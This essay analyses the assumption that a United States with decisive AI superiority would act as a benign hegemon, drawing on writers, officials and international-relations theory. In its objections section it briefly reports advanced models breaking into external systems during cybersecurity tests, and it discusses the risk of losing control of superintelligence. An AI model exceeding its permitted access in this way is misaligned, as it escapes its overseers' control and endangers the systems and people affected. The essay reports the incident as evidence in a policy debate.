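# The benevolent-hegemon premise in arguments for US decisive AI advantage

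## The argument for decisive advantage and the premise inside it

The benevolent-hegemon premise is the assumption that a democracy (in practice, the United States) with overwhelming superiority in artificial intelligence would use it to keep the peace and share the benefits rather than to dominate other countries. Since about 2024, several American officials, AI executives and writers have argued that the country should get so far ahead in AI that no rival, above all China, could challenge it. Most of the debate over their argument is about whether such a lead is possible and how dangerous a race for it would be, with much less attention to what the United States would do after winning.

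### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Definitions differ on how capable those humans are. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", one of many definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, perhaps as far ahead of people, Rendall and colleagues write, as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The argument for decisive advantage is about superintelligence, and AGI matters to it as the point at which AI could take over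 the work of improving AI.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined it as enough of a lead to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this may require much more than the ability to destroy an enemy, since Russia could destroy the United States with nuclear weapons but could not govern it. Being much stronger than an opponent is not enough either. Mateusz, who examined the race argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have violently resisted contact with stone-age technology, though no powerful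 state has had much to gain there. Bostrom's definition doesn't cover how the holder would use the advantage.

A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the others that it can set the rules between them. World politics normally has no authority above states, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Rendall and colleagues write that a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy. The extreme case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A state with a decisive advantage could choose how far to go, and a hegemon can stop well short of a singleton, leaving other countries with their own governments, laws and armies.

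### The argument in steps

Advocates seldom write the whole argument out. Its steps are these:

1. The first state to have superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all the others.
2. Some state will get it.
3. It is better for the United States to have this power than for an authoritarian state to have it.
4. So the United States should race to be first.

President Trump stated the argument briefly in September 2026, when reporters in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

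*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how superintelligence is supposed to bring overwhelming power. AI systems first take over AI research, so that the supply of human experts no longer limits progress. A small lead then grows by itself, because the better system also improves faster. The leader uses its AI to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, swarms of autonomous drones, and missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Eventually it can neutralise any opponent with little damage to itself, and shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force.

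The first step in this chain looks much less speculative than it did. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. The later steps are more doubtful. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent attacker. An essay from the Lowy Institute expresses doubt that the United States could keep a monopoly on the technology unless the advantage were decisive at once, since it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. A better model also does not guarantee a better army, because drones need minerals, factories, electricity and trained units, as Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?*.

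The claim that some state will get superintelligence is a forecast about choices, including American ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Several Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the two superpowers' choice between racing and a moratorium, and finds that a mutual moratorium can serve each state's own interest once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. According to the paper, the room for such a moratorium is small at present, though it may be growing.

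The conclusion also does not follow from the earlier steps alone. Other countries will react to an American race, so Mateusz treats as a separate claim the idea that racing remains the best American option after they react. Beall (2025), testifying to a House committee, said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and was open to a deal with China if both sides could verify it. Amodei now wants companies in democracies to slow down together while keeping the American lead.

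### What the preference for an American winner assumes

The case for preferring the United States usually starts from its political system. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that the political systems under which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that elected governments should be responsible for those rules. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition and biometric data against ethnic minorities, and warns that AI could automate repression that once needed many willing people.

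This is a strong argument about how a government treats its own people, but a decisive advantage would give the United States power over everyone else. If such an advantage is what its advocates say it is, no other state could restrain the United States once it had one, and the fate of people in India, Brazil or China would depend on what Americans chose to do. Elections influence that choice, but foreigners do not vote in them. In his newsletter Nonzero in February 2026, Robert Wright complains that American commentators judge countries by their internal affairs and seldom by their conduct abroad, a habit that flatters the United States. He grants for the sake of argument that Chinese dominance would be worrying, and asks why American dominance would not also be worrying, in a different way.

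Preferring an American winner therefore requires a claim about how the winner would behave. Mateusz calls this claim the "beneficial US hegemony thesis" and observes that it usually stays in the background, as does the question of whom the hegemony would benefit. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, came close to stating it in June 2026. He called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", but said that whether AI creates a superhero or a supervillain "depends on the actions that are taken" (quoted in *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), on the website of Senator Jim Banks).

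The claim has four parts, and evidence can support one of them while it undermines another:

- **Restraint.** The hegemon does not conquer other countries or coerce them.
- **Sharing.** It gives other countries access to the gains from advanced AI.
- **Self-government.** It lets other societies choose their own governments and laws.
- **Durability.** It goes on doing all this when its own government changes.

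A hegemon could respect every country's borders and still keep the new medicines for itself. It could also share them but demand political reform in return. Amodei's 2024 proposal for a coalition of democracies is closer to the second case, since it offers benefits to countries that support a strategy of promoting democracy.

A decisive advantage lasts only as long as nobody else builds a comparable system, and Amadori and colleagues describe stopping other countries' AI programmes as one of its main purposes. A hegemon that coerced nobody would lose its position to the first determined rival. Advocates can therefore promise only limited restraint, in which the United States would use force or threats only to stop rival superintelligence programmes. How much this limits the United States depends on what counts as such a programme. If AI runs most of a country's economy, the power to shut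 down its computing is close to power over the country.

### Better than China, or good enough

People who say that American dominance would be good may mean that it would be better than Chinese dominance (the comparative version of the premise) or that it would be preferable to a world with no dominant power (the absolute version). Such a world could come about if nobody builds superintelligence, if several states build it and none prevails, or if states agree to a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could commit in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever builds superintelligence first. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them.

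A little algebra shows which conclusion needs which version. Let A be the value of a world under American dominance, C its value under Chinese dominance and N its value with no dominant power. The comparative version is A > C, and the absolute version is A > N. Suppose that a race ends with one of the two countries dominant, and that the United States wins with probability p. The expected value of racing is then pA + (1 − p)C. If C is the worst of the three outcomes, racing beats a world with no dominant power only when

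p > (N − C) / (A − C).

Put A at 60, N at 50 and C at 10, on any scale. American dominance is the best of the three outcomes, and racing is still a mistake unless the United States has more than an 80 per cent chance of winning. Now lower A to 45. American dominance remains far better than Chinese dominance, but the threshold rises above 1 and no odds justify the race. The comparative version can thus tell an onlooker which winner to hope for. It cannot by itself show that anyone should try to win. (The formula also leaves out the risk of war on the way and the chance that neither country keeps control of its AI, both of which would lower the value of racing.)

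If a world with no dominant power is unattainable, N drops out, every increase in p is a gain, and the comparative version is enough for the race argument. The argument therefore depends heavily on the forecast that some state will get superintelligence. That forecast needs care because, as Mateusz warns, an American crash programme might provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat.

The comparative version does support the more modest goal of preventing Chinese dominance. Bauschard, a critic of the race, accepts that democracies need enough technological and military strength to deter aggression. Anthropic cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. It describes a continuing contest in which it thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Whether a lead of that size would be decisive is disputed. If other states could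 still resist, less would depend on American goodwill.

For the absolute version, advocates can draw on Bostrom, who argues that a single power at the top, which he calls a singleton, could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. A tolerable hegemon might well be preferable to several states with superintelligence and permanent fear of one another. But Bostrom also explains why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. Today, when a state ruins itself, other countries overtake it, its people emigrate, and its reformers have foreign models to copy. None of these correctives would operate under a bad singleton, and it might last forever.

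### What would count as evidence

Evidence about China is relevant only to the comparative version of the premise. Chinese repression, however bad, does not show that American dominance would be better than no dominance at all. Showing that requires evidence about the United States, or about dominant democracies generally, and each part of the premise needs a different kind of evidence.

The useful evidence of American restraint comes from cases where the United States could have coerced another country at little risk to itself and did not. Mateusz is somewhat reassured that it did not strike Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s. But both could have hit back at American forces or allies, and a decisive advantage would remove that danger. The years of American nuclear monopoly are a better test, and so are American dealings with weak states. Wars of choice against countries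 that could not retaliate would count against the premise, as would threats over trade or territory. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, even an advocate such as Leopold Aschenbrenner expects that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist the "terrible temptation" to use its power.

Selling AI to other countries can be mistaken for sharing it. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, described victory as a world that runs on American technology and not on China's, according to Transformer. Exports meant to keep customers away from a competitor are poor evidence of how the US would act without one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the winner's incentive to share power to disappear once superintelligence exists. Giving access on stable terms to countries that had nothing to offer in return would be better evidence that the US would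 share. Cutting countries off to win unrelated concessions would be evidence against this.

The test on self-government is how the United States has treated governments, especially elected ones, that it disliked and could remove. Pressure on a dictatorship to hold elections is a hard case because it overrides a government to give its people more say. Anyone who counts such pressure in favor of the premise should also count the installation of a friendly dictator against it. Some philosophers would add that a society that governs itself only by another's permission is not free, even if the permission never ends.

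Evidence of durability has to span administrations. It would include commitments that survived a change of party when the new president wanted to drop them, and occasions when courts, Congress or the armed forces stopped a president from abusing power. Good conduct by one government proves little, because small risks add up over many terms. If every four-year term carried an independent 5 per cent chance of a government that would abuse the advantage, the chance of a century without one would be about 28 per cent. At 1 per cent a term, it would be about 78 per cent. Real terms are not independent and nobody knows the true rate, but the abuse might never end if one such government could use the same AI to stay in office permanently.

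## How advocates have stated the premise since 2024

### Aschenbrenner's three offers

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the most detailed account of what a victorious United States would offer other countries. He expects the US government to take charge of AGI development before the end of the decade and wants it to make separate offers to its allies, the wider world and China.

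In *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes that close democratic allies join the American project itself. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use the weapons against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. In the AI version, Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members a broader industrial base. Aschenbrenner thinks such an alliance would also provide checks and balances on the use of superintelligence. An allied veto like the one in the Quebec Agreement is the only check in his plan that foreigners could apply, though Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

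A wider group of countries, including dictatorships, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a US commitment not to use it offensively against them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on technology with military uses. The models for this exchange are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, and Atoms for Peace, an American programme that helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology and began in 1953, four years after the first Soviet atomic test.

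Aschenbrenner would make an offer to China and other adversaries last, once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. They would get noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety norms. He thinks an earlier treaty would be too unstable, because a lead of months could be decisive and either side could get one by cheating. He relies on American military power to hold China to the bargain and names nothing that would hold the United States to it. He would make the offer to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch act of sabotage, a reason that applies only while China can still do damage. The United States has not reached the point at which he would make the offer. He hopes for a lead of about two years, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance.

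Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so puts his faith in error correction, experimentation and competition. He prefers a democratic winner more for this reason than because its values are better. It is a good reason because it doesn't require Americans to be unusually virtuous. But elections correct only the errors that voters suffer from or care about, and foreigners can't vote in American elections. Competition between states also corrects errors, and a decisive advantage would end it. The argument therefore supports an American victory only if the victor leaves other societies free to experiment, which is what the benevolent-hegemon premise assumes.

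He acknowledges the danger, warning of a "terrible temptation" to crush dissent and lock in one plan for humanity. He trusts the checks in the American constitutional tradition to prevent this because he thinks they have stood the test of time, and he is so confident in them that he wants the government in control "regardless of the Administration". On how the United States would treat everyone else, he relies mostly on the claim that the free world already owes its peace to American preeminence.

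### Altman's two futures

In July 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in the *Washington Post* that there were two possible futures and "no third option", according to *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024). In one, the United States and its allies advance an AI that "spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it". In the other, authoritarian states use AI to entrench and extend their power.

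There are at least two other possibilities: nobody dominates (N in the earlier algebra), or the United States wins and keeps most of the gains. Altman excludes the second by including shared gains in his description of an American lead, which makes the benevolent-hegemon premise part of the definition of winning.

Altman's four steps are mostly about getting and keeping the lead: better security, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new bodies to set norms for AI. For the last he points to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, which has no power to compel governments. In a passage that Lockwood reproduces in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, Altman says that new infrastructure would give American firms the computing power to expand access and spread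 the benefits. It is not obvious who the beneficiaries are. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, GZERO Media summarised the goal as ensuring that AI benefits all Americans, and detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Altman has since asked for more public control. Axios reported that in July 2026 he discussed with the White House how the government could build tools to slow AI development, and that he wanted the decisions made through democratic processes rather than by any one company. These would be American processes, however, and Axios mentions no role for other countries.

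### Amodei's entente and its revisions

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", named after a forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build up quickly, and deny adversaries chips and the machines that make them. It would use its lead to gain military superiority (the stick) and to offer the benefits of AI (the carrot) to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. The remaining adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually be better off giving up the competition than fighting a superior foe. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and the final triumph of liberal democracy seemed near.

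The benefits offered to other countries could be very large. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei describes a dream scenario in which developing countries grow by 20 per cent a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. He says little about what would make the coalition deliver these benefits. He writes that the plan requires "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick".

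Unlike Aschenbrenner, Amodei does not promise noninterference. He wants democracies to set the terms partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He imagines AI services that dictators cannot block, including one that would give every dissident an AI counterpart to Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He could fairly reply that uncensored information helps a people govern itself. But the Chinese Communist Party would have good reason to see the entente as a threat to its survival, however generous the benefits on offer, which makes it less likely to accept the bargain.

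Amodei published a sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. In it he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, and puts democracies with advanced AI second, behind the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of AI companies such as his own. He worries that because AI tools need very few people to operate them, a government could use them to get around the safeguards that keep soldiers and spies from turning on the population. He notes that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He argues that the world needs democracies to fight autocracies, but that, like an immune system, they can also attack what they protect.

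He would therefore forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice, but only under close oversight, because he fears leaving too few "fingers on the button". He argues that democracies should otherwise use AI for defence in every way that does not make them more like their adversaries.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier work. That is fair for the basic strategy, because Amodei still wants the United States and its allies to achieve "predominance" and contain the autocracies. But he has become more wary of democracies and less accommodating to autocracies. In 2024 he treated the injustices of democracies as faults that AI might help repair, while in 2026 he treats democracies as a possible source of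 tyranny. His discussion of geopolitics also no longer includes the bargain that the earlier essay offered autocracies. He now recommends using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from within, and raises the possibility that autocracy is an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists.

Most of the new limits protect a democracy's own citizens. The exception is a proposed international taboo, under which large-scale AI surveillance and some offensive uses of autonomous weapons might count as crimes against humanity. Amodei admits that the political climate is unfavorable to international norms. He also writes that a country without powerful AI would be as helpless against one that had it as mice in a war with humans. His main remedy is to keep autocracies from getting this power first, which does little for a country that is outside the coalition and fears it.

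In June 2026, Amodei returned to the idea of rewarding countries that join his coalition, with more definite terms. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend one another and help bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs, but would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, such as rules that put autonomous weapons under court oversight. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the standards, and the coalition would cut all non-members off from the supply chain.

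A club can set conditions for entry without ruling its members. Whether countries would be free to refuse depends on how badly they would fare outside it, and Amodei expects AI to be the dominant source of any nation's military and economic power. If he is right, a government that stayed out would be choosing poverty and weakness, and "full authority over its own affairs" would be worth less than it seems. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* placed the plan in the tradition of Cold War blocs. As in January, Amodei also focuses on limits at home. He would ban fully autonomous weapons domestically, where he sees no justification for using them against Americans, but he accepts that democracies may need them against foreign adversaries.

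Anthropic's corporate statements show a similar imbalance. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it to gain global military dominance, but it did not mention democracies in that prohibition. In the favourable scenario of its 2028 paper, Anthropic expects an American lead to provide leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Leverage over trade has little to do with preventing AI-powered tyranny, so even in an optimistic scenario by a company worried about abuse of AI, the United States uses its lead partly for ordinary national advantage.

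### Official language

These writers make promises on America's behalf that only the US government could keep, and the government has promised much less in its own documents.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. It called on Congress to provide money and multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and on the Pentagon to give the effort priority for scarce supplies. The recommendation contains no plan for what the country would do with AGI or offer to anyone else.

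An executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published that July, set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It offered other countries a commercial arrangement in which the United States would export its chips, models, applications and standards to all who were willing to join an American AI alliance, partly to keep them from turning to Chinese suppliers. The 2026 remarks by Trump and Brian Mast, quoted earlier, contain no promise of restraint or sharing.

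Because these documents contain no such promise, the offers in Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays do not count as American commitments. The omission is not evidence of a plan to dominate, since governments seldom announce limits on powers they do not yet have and the documents were written for an American audience.

| Text | What it offers other countries | What it asks in return | What would bind the United States |
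|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, to allies | A joint project | Talent, chips and industry | Allied consent, on the Quebec model |
| Situational Awareness, to other states | Peaceful benefits; no offensive use | No superintelligence of their own; safety rules | Nothing named |
| Situational Awareness, to China | Noninterference; peaceful benefits | Nonproliferation; safety norms | Nothing named |
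| Altman, July 2024 | Wider access and benefits | No specific terms | Norm-setting bodies without force |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Benefits of AI | Support for promoting democracy, or an end to competition | Good judgement |
| The Commission, November 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | American AI exports | Membership of an American alliance | Nothing named |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A taboo on the worst abuses | Observance of the taboo | Domestic law and oversight; international norms |
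| Amodei, June 2026 | Chips, benefits and mutual defence | Safeguards against AI repression | Domestic safeguards; shared coalition standards |

### Objections and replies

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy within days of Amodei's proposal. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". His own objection does not depend on one's view of American hegemony. He argues in *The Hopium Wars* that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but a race to AGI is a "suicide race" that both sides lose as soon as either finishes. In his view, an American race would all but guarantee a Chinese one, and both countries would cut corners on safety, while AI developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He would rather both countries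 built narrower AI tools that people can control.

The risk of losing control of AI weakens the case for racing when the alternative is a world with no dominant power. In the earlier example, American dominance was worth 60 and a world with no dominant power 50. Suppose the winner keeps control of its AI with probability q, and a loss of control is worth 0. Even a certain American victory is then worth only 60q, which is more than 50 only if q is above 83 per cent. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, the choice is between an American victory worth 60q and a Chinese one worth 10q, so the American one is better at any q above zero, provided that q is the same for both. Against this version of the argument, Tegmark has to argue that racing itself lowers q.

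Advocates reply that a large lead raises it. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months at the critical moment, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Amodei wants to slow China by denying it chips, then use the time gained for more careful development. This answers Tegmark only if the leader does slow down. In January 2026 Amodei called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he wanted companies in democracies to slow down together, which brings him closer to Tegmark on pace, though not on the need for a lead.

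Events have supported Tegmark's argument about control. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that advanced models broke into external systems during cybersecurity tests. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had just petitioned Washington for international tools to slow AI development.

Robert Wright's complaint about judging countries by their internal affairs applies well to Amodei's ranking of threats. Amodei says he puts China first because it best combines AI prowess, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Two of the three criteria concern domestic politics, and none is about how often a country has attacked or coerced others. The magazine Current Affairs made a harsher version of the point, calling Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objecting that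 he was helping to arm a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission.

Amodei can answer that he now counts democracies as a threat too. He could add that an autocracy with the same power would probably be worse, because nobody inside it could stop its ruler. Anthropic similarly trusts democracies because governments that answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. This is a reasonable defence, but only of the comparative version of the premise, that a democracy would be safer with this power than an autocracy. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* doubts that "democratic" fits even within the US, since OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems.

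Critics of Aschenbrenner's outlook, which he calls "AGI realism", dispute that the United States would have the power that the offers assume. They argue that most wars are limited and that political will often decides them more than technology does. Aschenbrenner's counterexample is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The war is good evidence that better technology can defeat an army in the open, but much weaker evidence that the winner could police every data centre on earth for decades, as a nonproliferation regime might require. If the critics are right, the United States would find it harder both to dominate other countries and to keep the peace among them.

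Advocates could give a better answer than their usual ones by proposing that America's allies demand binding limits on American conduct, and a veto like Britain's. The allies have leverage today because the most advanced chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. That leverage would shrink once AI helped the United States make everything itself, so the allies would have to use it early. Amodei wants the allies to share this technology freely with one another and deny it to adversaries. Neither he nor Aschenbrenner proposes making its supply conditional on how the United States behaves.

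## Theories of how a dominant democracy behaves

Apart from an allied veto, advocates of an American lead have proposed little that would force a victorious United States to treat other countries well. It might do so anyway, because it served American interests or because democracies tend to behave that way. Some theories of international relations give reason to expect this, and others give reason to doubt it. Their founders were thinking of leading states that were strong but still needed allies, trading partners, soldiers and some consent from the people they led. A decisive AI lead could reduce all of these needs, so a theory that fits past American behavior may not predict how the United States would act with superintelligence.

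### Peace and open trade as the leader's interest

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump became so long and deep because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabiliser had to keep its own market open to goods that nobody else would buy, go on lending abroad when private lenders stopped, and supply cash in a financial panic. Every trading country gains from these services whether or not it pays for them, so most leave others to pay, and only a very large economy gains enough to pay for them alone.

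Suppose that an open and peaceful order is worth B to the world as a whole and costs c to maintain. A country that receives a share s of the benefit will maintain the order by itself when sB > c. If B is 100 and c is 10, a country with a 30 per cent share gains 20 by maintaining the order, while one with a 2 per cent share would lose 8. The leading country acts in its own interest, and other countries benefit as a side effect. This argument supports the premise better than an appeal to American good character does, because it does not require the leader to be kind.

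The decades after 1945 best support the theory. In *Crisis of the Old Order*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry says the United States provided its partners with security, stability and open markets. West Germany and Japan went from defeated enemies to two of the world's three largest economies. But for nearly all of that time the United States had a Soviet rival, which gave it a second reason to make its allies rich.

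Robert Gilpin gives a less favorable account of the leading state in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argues that a dominant state writes the rules of trade and territory mainly to suit itself, and that other states accept them because they get some benefit and cannot change them. Over time, the rules cost more to enforce and technology spreads to potential challengers, until one of them finds it worthwhile to fight for new rules. Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that a state strong enough to supply order alone may also be strong enough to make others pay for it, perhaps more than their share. Whether it does so depends partly on the cost of coercion.

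AI could change that cost. If the leader in the example dictates terms instead, the world's total benefit falls to 70 because resentful countries trade and invest less. The leader takes half of that and spends 20 on enforcement, which leaves 15. An open order gives it 20, so even a selfish leader keeps the order open. But if AI cuts the cost of maintaining either order by three quarters, the leader gets 27.5 from the open order and 30 from the coercive one, so a selfish leader would choose coercion. The numbers are invented, but the same percentage cut in enforcement costs will always save more in the order that costs more to enforce.

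Trade could also matter less. *AI and International Security*, by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), recalls that the Haber-Bosch process reduced Germany's need for natural saltpetre to make explosives, and that this independence slowly unsettled alliances. Researchers are now using AI to look for alternatives to rare earths. For now, the United States depends heavily on foreign materials. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China controls 98 per cent of the global gallium supply and processes 90 per cent of the world's rare earths.

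If AI ended that dependence, many countries might have nothing the United States wanted, which could make them safer. Rendall and colleagues note that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, and a hegemon with no use for other countries' oil or land has little reason to seize it. But it would also have no selfish reason to share its medicines or keep its markets open. Hegemonic stability theory would then predict that the hegemon would neglect other countries more than plunder them, which supports the premise's claim about restraint more than its claim about sharing.

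### Restraint as a way to make a lead last

Ikenberry's theory starts with a state that has just won a great war. It can dominate the countries around it, withdraw, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, which gives them reason to resist the victor or arm against it. So the victor offers to bind itself by joining alliances and institutions that give others a say and make it harder for the victor to use its power arbitrarily. In return, the weaker states accept its leadership. The victor gives up some gains now for an order that is easier to enforce and rules that will still favour it once it is weaker. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. A democracy can offer it more credibly than a dictatorship because outsiders can follow its debates and lobby its officials.

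The theory made one good prediction, that America's alliances would keep their influence after the Soviet threat had gone. Many realists expected the opposite and were wrong, at least for the 1990s. Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), attributes the alliances' survival to the "binding" effect of institutions. Others think the theory relies on too kind a view of history. An essay from the Cato Institute accepts that the postwar world was more prosperous and peaceful than what came before, but argues that nostalgia for a liberal order obscures the violence and coercion that helped create it. An institution can also restrain how the hegemon treats members such as Germany without protecting countries outside it.

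A selfish victor gains from restraint because its lead will fade. If domination is worth 10 a year but yields nothing once the lead runs out after 20 years, while a restrained order is worth 6 a year for 50 years, restraint wins by 300 to 200. If the lead lasts all 50 years, domination wins by 500 to 300. A decisive AI lead might last indefinitely. It would also remove the victor's other reason for restraint, which is that weaker states can make trouble while the lead lasts.

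A hegemon might still take out this kind of insurance if it doubted that its lead would last. Experts disagree about whether such a lead would last. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) reported a survey of more than 350 experts. Of these, 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 46 per cent expected only two or three. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, considers both a phase in which only one superpower has AGI and a phase in which both do. An American government that expected others to catch up would have good reason to build institutions while it was still ahead.

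Strategic restraint therefore supports the premise best when the American lead is large but not decisive. This is a problem for advocates, who want a lead that cannot fade. They could reply that a government will not know whether its advantage is permanent, so prudence would keep it restrained. That is plausible in the early months, but less so with every year in which no challenger appears.

### The limits of the democratic peace

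Democracies have very rarely, if ever, fought wars with one another. Political scientists usually explain this democratic peace by shared norms, by accountable leaders, or by both. The first explanation is that people who settle disputes at home through argument, votes and courts carry the habit abroad. They expect other democracies to do the same, so neither side has to fear a surprise attack while they negotiate. The second is that elected leaders avoid wars because they answer to the people who would pay for the fighting and die in it. Immanuel Kant made this kind of argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), writing that citizens would hesitate to start a war if they had to bear its hardships themselves. Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett tested both explanations on data from 1946 to 1986 and found support for each, but more consistent support for norms.

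The premise is about how a democracy would treat all countries, but the democratic peace covers only relations between democracies. Michael Doyle, who revived Kant's argument in 1983, stressed that liberal states have fought many wars against non-liberal ones, and he traced both the peace and the wars to the same convictions. A government that trusts others because they rule by consent will distrust those that do not. The norms that democracies share would therefore not protect China, Vietnam or Saudi Arabia, and might even provide a motive for overthrowing their governments.

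The democratic peace also depends on whether Americans see the other country as a democracy. Ido Oren showed in 1995 that American political scientists, including Woodrow Wilson, had thought well of Imperial Germany's constitution before Germany and the United States became rivals. A hegemon that decides for itself which countries are democracies can stop counting a government as one when that government displeases it.

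Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued in 1999 that because elected leaders lose office when wars fail, they choose wars they expect to win and then fight hard. On this account, two democracies are unattractive targets for each other, but accountability gives a democracy less reason to avoid war with a weak country, even though any war takes lives and money. If the US had a decisive AI lead, every other country would be weak by comparison.

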